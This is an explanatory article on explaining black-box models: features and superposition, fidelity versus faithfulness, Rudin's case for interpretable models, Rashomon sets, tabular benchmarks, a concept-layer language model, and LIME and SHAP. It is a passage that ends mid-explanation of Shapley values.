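# Explaining a black-box model's internal representations: methods, limits and the choice of a simpler model

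## What is being explained, and what counts as an approximation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that develops ways for people to understand how a trained model reaches its outputs. It usually studies black-box models, whose workings a person cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model may be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. Large neural networks are opaque even to their developers, who choose the training procedure but not the parameter values it produces. Developers can instead build an interpretable model, which is simple enough to follow from the start, or they can keep the black box and produce a post-hoc explanation of it. That explanation may be a small model that imitates the black box, a set of named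 concepts, a diagram or a sentence. Nearly all such explanations are approximations, so it matters what each one leaves out or gets wrong.

The problem is older than today's networks. In the 1970s MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. Neural networks had no such list, and by the 1990s some researchers were trying to extract rules from them. Others studied the networks' internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces that work from Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 papers on concepts spread across many units, through the 2014 discovery that early layers of an image network detect edges, to automated methods that by 2024 were extracting millions of candidate concepts from language models.

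### One input, three hidden numbers

Take an invented network that scores loan applicants for risk. It has three inputs: missed payments, number of children and months of savings. An applicant with 3 missed payments, 1 child and 2 months of savings enters as (3, 1, 2). Between input and output sits a hidden layer of three neurons, each of which computes one number:

- neuron 1: missed payments + children = 4
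- neuron 2: missed payments − children = 2
- neuron 3: savings = 2

The list (4, 2, 2) is the activation for this applicant. The output step adds the numbers from neurons 1 and 2 and subtracts the number from neuron 3, giving a risk score of 4. Real networks also apply a nonlinear step between layers, such as turning negative numbers into zero. This example omits it to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A large language model has dozens of layers, and at each one it computes an activation of thousands of numbers for every word position.

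The activation (4, 2, 2) is a point in three-dimensional space. One more missed payment moves it by (1, 1, 0), to (5, 3, 2), and the step would be the same from any starting point. One more child moves it by (1, −1, 0), and one more month of savings by (0, 0, 1). These steps are directions in activation space, and the activation is their sum, each multiplied by the amount present: 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, −1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (4, 2, 2). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the general case as $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is a direction and $f_i$ is the amount of it present.

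A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. The linear representation hypothesis holds that trained networks represent concepts as directions, though *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) repeats a warning from the researcher Chris Olah that "feature" is hard to define. We know the directions in the toy example because somebody made them up, but researchers have to estimate those in a trained network, and some may stand for concepts that have no human name.

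Neuron 1 alone gives 4 both for this applicant and for one with no missed payments, four children and the same savings, whose risk score is −2. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. The layer as a whole has lost no information. The directions for missed payments and for children are at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Half the sum of neurons 1 and 2 gives the missed payments, and half their difference gives the children. An engineer could rewrite the layer so that each neuron carried one input, and adjust the output step to match, without changing any applicant's score.

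*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that features need not line up with individual neurons because the architecture fixes the axes, training fixes the directions that represent features, and nothing forces the two to match. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites neuron 1929 in the image classifier ResNet50, which responds strongly to pictures of both lipstick and wild boars. The nonlinear steps in real networks concentrate some meaning in single neurons, but such polysemantic neurons remain. Networks also seem to hold more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition, in which case no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own neuron.

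### Behaviour, information, computation

"Explaining the model" can mean explaining at least three things: its behaviour, the information in its activations, or the computation that produces its output. The toy network's output is 2 × missed payments − savings, so the number of children does not affect its behaviour. Its activations still contain the exact number of children, but the computation from hidden layer to output adds neurons 1 and 2, which cancels that number.

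An investigator who looked only at the information in the lender's model would correctly report that it encodes family size, but might wrongly conclude that it treats parents differently. Nor could the investigator tell the original network from the engineer's rewritten version by behaviour alone. Each family of methods approximates one of the three targets.

| Target | Methods that approximate it | What they cannot show alone |
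|---|---|---|
| Input-output behaviour | Surrogates, which imitate the outputs; attribution scores and saliency maps, which rate how much each input mattered | What happens between input and output |
| Information in activations | Probes, which read off a chosen property; sparse autoencoders, which split activations into learned features; sentences generated from activations | Whether the model uses the information |
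| Computation from one activation to the next | Circuit diagrams; simpler replacements for a layer | Whether other pathways do the same work |

The boundaries depend on what researchers do next. A probe shows only that a property can be read from the activation, but Barez and colleagues treat it as part of an explanation of the mechanism once someone alters the activation along the probe's direction and measures the effect. Researchers who study the computation also disagree about what its parts are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists single neurons, features, circuits of interacting components and, for networks that run over time, the path the activation follows.

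### An explanation as a small model on a region

Most research on explanation does not formally define it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11 percent contained any formal definition of their goal.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, do supply one. They approximate networks that rank recipes with short sets of logical rules, and they build on Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a method for explaining one prediction at a time. Let $f$ be the black box, $\mathcal{T}$ a class of candidate models and $A$ a region of possible inputs. Let $L(T, f, A)$ measure how badly a candidate $T$ matches $f$ on $A$, and let $\Omega(T)$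 measure the complexity of $T$, for instance its number of rules. Then $T$ is an approximation of $f$ on $A$, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

$$L(T, f, A) \le \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T', f, A) + \varepsilon,$$

and it is an explanation if, in addition, $\Omega(T) \le \kappa$. In words, $T$ does nearly as well as anything in its class could, and it is small enough to read. If $A$ covers all the inputs that matter for the task, the explanation is global. If $A$ is a small neighbourhood of one input, it is local.

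The loan network shows how the choice of one threshold limits the other. Suppose that missed payments and savings are independent and each range from 0 to 4, with every value equally common. Let the candidates be linear formulas, let error be the average squared difference from the network's score, and let complexity be the number of inputs a formula uses. With no inputs, the best formula is the constant 2, and its error is 10. With one input, the best formula is 2 × missed payments − 2, and the error falls to 2. With two inputs, the error is zero. A one-input explanation therefore requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2, and no explanation satisfies both $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Shrinking the region solves this, because the one-input formula is perfect among applicants with exactly two months of savings.

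Ribeiro and colleagues express the same trade-off as a single objective. LIME selects the model that minimises the sum of error and complexity, giving more weight to errors on inputs close to the one being explained. For text, they set complexity to infinity above a fixed number of words, which acts as a threshold like $\kappa$.

The inequality compares $T$ with the best candidate in the class, not with $f$. If the class contains only straight-line formulas and $f$ curves sharply, even the best candidate may fit $f$ poorly, and a slightly worse one still counts as an approximation. The formal condition given by Fossemò and colleagues therefore does not guarantee the "high fidelity" they attribute to an explanation. Anyone who reports an explanation should also report its error relative to $f$. The choice of $\Omega$ is also open. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability"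 in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares interpretability to description length, the size of the shortest full description of a model. This is a sensible measure, but it does not settle how short the description must be for a model to count as interpretable.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the model it explains. For outputs, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines it as agreement between the two over a stated distribution of inputs, with the average squared difference between their outputs as the loss. Measuring it requires only the model's outputs. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a surrogate can match an inaccurate model perfectly.

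For activations the common score is the fraction of variance explained. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They then compute

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance from activation to reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance from activation to the mean activation}}.$$

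Always guessing the mean activation earns 0 and perfect reconstruction earns 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A reconstruction can score high and still lose information that the output depends on. Suppose the number of children in the loan network also ranges from 0 to 4, independently of the rest. A reconstruction that replaces the number of children with its average, and is otherwise exact, scores 0.6. Replacing savings with its average instead gives 0.8. Yet only the 0.6 reconstruction yields the right risk score for every applicant. The measure gives more weight to quantities that vary more, whether or not the output depends on them.

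This distortion can be very large in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction in the middle of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B holds about 99.9 percent of the variance. The paper's sparse autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance because they rebuilt that direction almost exactly, but they missed 33 percent of the variance in the other directions. When reconstruction along the dominant direction is nearly perfect, the score understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-w)$, where $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. The factor was roughly 890 in this case. A score of 0.9996 from one model therefore cannot be ranked against 0.7 from another without knowing how the variance is spread in each.

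### Fidelity without faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes with. An approximation can have fidelity without being faithful, and Rudin gives the standard example. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. In the data Rudin worked with, age and criminal history are both correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, even though the model does not take race as an input.

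Rudin thinks that something like this happened to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal record. A good fit on existing defendants cannot show whether COMPAS depends on race, because race and record vary together among them. Separating their effects would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

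Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured a gap of this kind between language models. They compared eleven models in pairs on yes-or-no reading questions. They first correlated the models' confidence in the answers, then deleted sentences from the prompt and correlated the changes in confidence. The median squared correlation was 0.718 for confidence and 0.451 for the changes. Some of the gap arises because models that answer correctly agree with each other however they reach the answer. The gap narrows when questions are split by correct answer, and it reverses on questions that both models answered correctly. None of the eleven models had been trained to imitate another, so the results are most relevant to borrowing an explanation from a different model.

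Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. Ribeiro and colleagues call a surrogate "locally faithful" when its outputs match the model's near the input being explained, which is fidelity. Shi and colleagues use a stricter scale, on which a reconstruction can replace an activation and preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation. They reserve "mechanistic faithfulness" for accounts that correctly predict the effects of changes they were not fitted to.

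### Who wants the explanation

Developers mostly want to find out what went wrong, and they can inspect the model's internals. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which prompts translated into English were paired with responses left in the original language. A rough explanation is enough for this purpose if it suggests where to look, because the developer can then check the data.

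Outside auditors can often study only a model's behaviour, because the interfaces of many commercial language models return just text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely words. Behaviour can still be informative. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model used only queries to examine medical risk models with planted flaws, taking a median of 16 minutes per run. Its surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, a rescaled probability, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. The paper reports these numbers as faithfulness, but they measure fidelity. An auditor also needs a wide region $A$, because a flaw may lie outside the areas that local explanations happen to cover.

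A person affected by a decision needs an explanation of their own case, in terms they can dispute. Fossemò and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act as sources of pressure for such explanations when automated decisions affect individuals. The reader's background determines $\kappa$. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that practitioners may be able to interpret a small network of probabilities, while lay people would prefer a few weighted factors. What an explanation omits matters as much as its length. For example, Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and that judges are supposed to add that themselves, though many may not know this.

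In practice, explanations tend to serve the people who build models. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked a small group of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Debugging was a goal for 52.9 percent and regulatory compliance for 8.8 percent, and 44.1 percent had trouble explaining the results to end users.

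## Deciding whether a simpler model would be enough

Before choosing an explanation method, developers should find out whether the task needs a black box, because they won't have one to explain if a model that people can read is good enough. They can write down what the model must achieve, fit candidates starting with the simplest, and deploy the first one that meets every requirement, which is the simplest sufficient model. Developers must set the requirements before they see the results. Otherwise, anyone who prefers the black box can decide afterwards that an extra half point of accuracy was essential.

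Accuracy is rarely the only requirement. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) say that an insurer's pricing model should show exactly how each rating factor affects the price, identify which pairs of factors interact, rank the factors by importance and leave out those that matter little. Insurers may also need smooth curves, and prices that never fall as a known risk rises. They propose a neural additive model, which gives each factor or pair of factors its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. One plot shows everything a small network does, so nobody has to follow its weights. They report that the model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons on synthetic and real insurance data.

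Developers can also build a preference for simplicity into the fitting itself. Rudin writes the objective for a set of logical rules as

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{size}(f) \right),$$

where size might be the number of rules. The parameter $\lambda$ is the error a developer would accept in order to remove one rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule stays only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. This puts a price on each rule, whereas a fixed tolerance limits the total loss of accuracy. The two work together: $\lambda$ helps to produce the candidates and the tolerance decides between them.

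Fitting a black box early makes sense even if nobody intends to deploy it, because there is otherwise no way to know how much less accurate a simple model is. Rudin, who opposes deploying black boxes in high-stakes settings, accepts them as a benchmark.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, a lender tests a black box and a short scorecard on 10,000 past applicants who were not in either model's training data. The lender has decided in advance to accept the scorecard if its error rate is at most 1 percentage point higher than the black box's.

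| | Black box right | Black box wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard right | 8,270 | 200 |
| Scorecard wrong | 230 | 1,300 |

The black box errs on 1,500 applicants and the scorecard on 1,530, a gap of 0.3 points. Only the applicants on whom the models differ affect that gap: the scorecard alone is wrong on $b = 230$ and the black box alone on $c = 200$. With $n = 10{,}000$, the standard error of the gap is

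$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 0.21 \text{ points},$$

which gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.1 to 0.7 points. The whole interval lies below 1 point, so the scorecard passes.

The scorecard passes because the interval rules out a loss larger than the lender can accept, not because it includes zero. A test on 1,000 applicants with the same proportions would give an interval of about −1.0 to 1.6, which also includes zero but does not rule out such a loss. A small test that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. The result also depends on accounting for the fact that both models scored the same applicants. If the lender compared 15.0 percent with 15.3 percent as if they came from separate groups, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.3 and the scorecard would fail.

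An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in one group. Suppose 500 of the applicants are self-employed, and 40 of the scorecard's 230 extra errors fall among them, against 5 of the black box's 200. The scorecard is then 7 points worse for the self-employed, even though it passes the test overall. A lender that cares about this has to set a tolerance for each group, and perhaps for each type of error, since refusing a good borrower and accepting a bad one have different costs. A lender that tries twenty scorecards should choose among them on one set of applicants and test the chosen one on another, because the best score of the twenty is partly due to luck.

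### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin begins by arguing that if an explanation matched the black box on every input, the developer could deploy the explanation and discard the black box. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases misdescribes it in the other 10 percent, and the person reading it cannot tell which cases those are.

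Rudin's argument is a little hasty, because an explanation can be correct about one decision and useless for others, and a local surrogate aims only to be correct about the one. But Rudin is right that the reader needs a way to tell whether a particular explanation is good, and most explanations don't come with one.

Complexity also causes practical problems. Anyone troubleshooting a black box that comes with a separate explanation model has to check two models instead of one. More inputs also mean more chances for data entry errors. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. For 130 inputs, the share is 73 percent if the errors are independent.

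Still, a court or hospital might put up with all this if the black box were much more accurate. The argument therefore depends on Rudin's claim that it usually is not, at least for structured data whose columns mean something. One piece of evidence is a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

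- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three priors.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS.

This comparison shows that courts gained no accuracy from COMPAS's secrecy, but it is limited evidence about machine learning because it doesn't test a simple model against a complex learned one. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

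Two of Rudin's examples suggest that a simpler model can be enough. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate final models were sparse. If this is typical, a contest on a fixed dataset understates the value of a readable model, because it leaves out the stage at which people learn from the model.

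Simple models can still be hard to build. Finding the best short rule list is a hard search problem, and choosing meaningful inputs takes expertise that many organisations lack. CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute, but only because its designers had proved theorems that let it skip most of the candidate lists. Developers can also make little money from a three-rule list, because anyone can copy it.

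### Why accurate simple models might exist

Rudin says of the applications she has worked on that none needed a black box. That is experience, and it would be more convincing with a reason behind it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer one. Given a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, let $\hat{L}(f)$ be the error of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat{f}$ the model with the lowest error. The Rashomon set contains every model that does almost as well:

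$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}.$$

The Rashomon set contains the models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class. If the ratio is large, the developer has a wide choice of models, and some of them may be simple.

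"May" becomes "must" under certain conditions. Picture each model as a point, with similar models close together. Suppose that

- the loss changes smoothly, so that moving a distance $\delta$ changes it by at most $K\delta$, and
- every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance $\delta$.

The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius $\delta$ that fit inside it, because each ball contains at least one simple model. A larger set has room for more balls, so this minimum is higher.

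The second condition matters most here. When it holds for the best model $\hat{f}$, some simple model lies within $\delta$ of $\hat{f}$ and has a loss at most $K\delta$ higher. If $K\delta$ is no more than $\theta$, that simple model is in the Rashomon set, however small the set is. A larger set contains more simple models, which makes it more likely that one of them also satisfies other demands, such as fairness. If simple models cannot approximate good complex ones, even a large Rashomon set is not guaranteed to contain a simple model.

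Semenova and colleagues also analyze an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample from the complex one. If 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are nearly optimal on the true distribution of cases, a random sample of 526 is enough to ensure, with 99 percent probability, that the best model in the sample comes close to the best of all. If only 0.1 percent are nearly optimal, the sample has to contain 5,156. Real scorecards and rule lists are not random samples, so these figures illustrate the logic and should not guide a project.

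Nobody can measure the Rashomon set for the true distribution, and the other conditions are hard to check in practice. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest an indirect test based on running several standard algorithms. If they perform about equally well without overfitting, the set may be large and a search for a simple model may succeed. The test takes little effort and is worth running, but it can mislead, because several large neural networks may perform about equally well on a task where no short rule list comes close.

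Their experiments also give some support to starting with simple models and adding complexity gradually. They fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets. In every dataset, larger model classes reduced the error at first. After a certain point the error stayed roughly constant while the Rashomon ratio fell, so the extra complexity added many poor models and hardly any better ones. That point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

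Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute the large Rashomon ratios for data about courts, hospitals and loans partly to noise. They show that noisier data lead to larger ratios, given the way practitioners usually train models. This fits the examples, because whether someone is arrested again or repays a loan depends on many things that no database records, and a complex model cannot use information missing from its data.

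### Recent comparisons on tabular data

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is among the best-known attempts to match black boxes on tables. It predicts with a sum,

$$\text{score} = a + \sum_{j} s_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} s_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

where $a$ is a constant, each $s_j$ is a curve for one input and each $s_{jk}$ a surface for one pair. A fixed formula then converts the score into a probability. Training goes round the inputs in turn. At each step it fits a small decision tree on a single input to the errors that remain, and it repeats this over many rounds. The final curves average several such models, each trained on a different part of the data. To make a prediction, the EBM looks up one number per curve or surface and adds them, so the list of numbers is an exact explanation and not an approximation.

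*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces a benchmark that compares EBMs with logistic regression, a simpler model, and with random forests and XGBoost, two black boxes built from many decision trees. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
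|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 ± 0.003 | 0.903 ± 0.002 | 0.927 ± 0.001 | 0.928 ± 0.002 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 ± 0.030 | 0.890 ± 0.008 | 0.851 ± 0.018 | 0.898 ± 0.013 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 ± 0.002 | 0.950 ± 0.007 | 0.981 ± 0.003 | 0.981 ± 0.003 |

The EBM matches or beats both black boxes on all three tasks. This is good evidence that a more readable model is not necessarily less accurate, although the benchmark covers only three datasets and comes from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that supplies EBMs. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained their own EBMs, they obtained 0.929, 0.887 and 0.983.

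The logistic regression column also helps a developer find the simplest model that is good enough. Logistic regression trails the EBM by 0.021 on income, far more than the variation between runs. It trails by 0.003 on heart disease and 0.002 on fraud, so even the EBM may be more complicated than those two tasks require.

AUROC is also a poor way to state a requirement. On the fraud dataset, the standard EBM missed 26 of 123 frauds and raised 10 false alarms, while a version with pretraining and tuning missed 18 and raised 3. A bank would care a great deal about catching eight more frauds, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.983 to 0.985. An additive form makes a model readable only if people know what its inputs mean. The inputs in this dataset are anonymised, so an analyst can see exactly how much each one contributed without knowing what it is.

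The readable form did prove useful on the income data. The standard EBM ranked sex as its fourth most important input. When Liyanage and Thayasivam retuned it with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women, sex fell to tenth and the AUROC stayed at about 0.93. This result is expected when the Rashomon set is large. The lower ranking does not prove that the new model is fair, since other inputs may carry some of the same information as sex.

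### Where no small model competes

All of this evidence concerns tables with meaningful columns. In images and text, a sum of separate contributions misses most of what matters, because the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing and the effect of the word "not" depends on what follows it. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), Gao, Meng and colleagues conclude that additive models were insufficient for complex language tasks. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) accepts much of Rudin's criticism of explanations but thinks the remedy is outdated: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

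Rudin concedes that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision and that sparsity makes no sense for pixels. For images, she therefore uses a different standard of interpretability and describes networks with an added layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images. To identify a bird, such a network compares patches of the photograph with prototypes such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, then adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. Users can inspect the sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities, so they have no explanation of why two patches count as similar.

 

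Leonelli's objection is decisive for whole language models, but many decisions that involve language do not need a language model to make them. For cases such as benefit claims, Leonelli suggests dividing the work. A language model reads the documents and proposes values for variables such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, then does the reasoning. Claimants could dispute a particular value or link, and they can check "employed: yes" far more easily than an unexplained refusal. The language model can still misread a letter, and Leonelli counts the translation from text to variables as an unsolved problem.

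### A concept layer inside a language model

Another option is to keep the large network and make one part of it readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from those alone. Gao and colleagues note that such models often lose accuracy because the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Hybrid versions add a side channel for the missing information, which recovers accuracy but makes the model somewhat less transparent.

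The company Guide Labs applied the hybrid idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a layer just before the output that splits each activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

$\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, from a library of 33,732 concepts that the company's software extracted from training text. $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output step is linear, the score of each possible next word splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts plus a remainder.

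Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the three parts would add up to exactly $h$ even if the concepts were badly chosen, so the decomposition should be judged by how much the named concepts explain. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 percent of the output scores' total magnitude before instruction tuning, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. They considered dropping the remainder but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. The layer also leaves most of the network unexplained, since it holds about 4 percent of the parameters and an opaque transformer still determines which concepts are active.

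Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, in two architectures and over a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure how much the layer reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the reduction is small and stays fixed as scale increases. The result is encouraging but not settled. In the smallest models, the layer held up to 89 percent of the parameters, which handicapped them and, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, probably made improvement with scale look steeper than it is. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

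The Steerling-8B base model averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times more compute, had averages from 48.2 to 67.3, with a mean of 57.8. This is consistent with Guide Labs' description of Steerling-8B as within about 10 percent of its peers' average. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks and five peers averaged 45.4. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the peers also differed in data and training. A better test would compare Steerling-8B with a model of the same size trained on the same data without the concept layer.

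The layer also lets users steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations, but describing the concept in the prompt is simpler and worked at least as well. On a late pretraining checkpoint, steering scored 1.020 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept strength and text quality, while prompting scored 1.156. Further training raised the steering score to 1.148.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these findings because its product Clarity serves Steerling-8B to users. It has also released the base and instruction-tuned models, so outsiders can test them.

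### What official guidance asks for

The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published joint guidance called *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* in 2020. They advised organisations to use a black box only after considering its risks and impacts, and only with additional tools that make its results explainable. This puts the burden on organisations to justify using a black box, but the guidance is advice and the decision remains theirs.

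Rudin observes that the EU's data protection regulation calls for an explanation, not an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful. Leonelli interprets the AI Act's rules on transparency and human oversight as requiring that people can contest a high-risk system's reasoning, though the Act does not say this explicitly. In his view, post-hoc explanations do not let people contest that reasoning.

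Rudin makes two proposals that go further. The stronger one would forbid organisations to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A regulator enforcing it would have to define "equally well" and decide which data and groups to use for the comparison. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under that rule, the invented lender could still deploy its black box, but it would have to publish the scorecard's 15.3 percent error rate next to the black box's 15.0 percent.

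## Approximating the model's outputs with a simpler model

An auditor who cannot inspect a model's internals can fit a simpler surrogate model to its outputs, either around one input or over the whole range of inputs. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) still describes LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted methods for explaining single predictions. Both assign each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction, and both require choices that can change those numbers a great deal.

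### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues describe a way to find which words mattered when, for example, a classifier filed a newsgroup post under "atheism".

1. Represent the post as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Changing a one to a zero deletes the word.
2. Delete random sets of words to produce thousands of altered posts, and record the classifier's probability of "atheism" for each.
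3. Give more weight to altered posts that are closer to the original.
4. Select a few words that predict the recorded probabilities well, and fit a linear formula to them. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $x$ is the original post, $z$ an altered one, $z'$ its list of ones and zeros, $f$ the classifier and $D$ a distance. The penalty $\Omega$ enforces the word limit mentioned earlier, here called $K$. Searching every set of $K$ words would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the formula.

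The newsgroup classifier was right on 94 percent of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so accuracy on them could not reveal the problem.

The user's most important choice is the width $\sigma$, which determines how far the neighbourhood extends. Imagine a lender whose black box gives these risk scores for different loan sizes, with everything else about the applicant fixed:

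| Loan size (thousands) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

For an applicant who wants 5,000, a line fitted to loans of 4,000 to 6,000 falls by 5 points per thousand, so borrowing more appears to lower the risk. A line fitted to the whole table, with equal weights, rises by 3.6 points per thousand. The narrow line fits its three points exactly, and the wide one explains 65 percent of the variance. Both are correct for their neighbourhoods, but an applicant deciding whether to ask for less money would get opposite advice from them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) gives the default width for tabular data as 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. This width does not depend on how sharply the output changes.

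Linear formulas also fit some models badly at any useful width. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared three kinds of local surrogate on networks of increasing complexity, and the linear one lost fidelity fastest. Soft decision trees, which blend their branches instead of choosing one, stayed the most faithful, though they are harder to read than a short list of weights. LIME also cannot explain some behaviour because of how it represents the input. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent image patches can explain.

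Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well the surrogate fits, which seems like the minimum. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures fit by sampling 50,000 neighbours and computing the root mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities. Users should also run LIME several times, because it samples at random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), rerunning LIME changed its ranking of inputs more than converting a continuous input into bins did.

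### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a score of 10 when it has neither income nor payment history, 30 with income alone, 20 with history alone and 60 with both. The credit each input deserves depends on which one the model receives first, so the rule averages over the orders:

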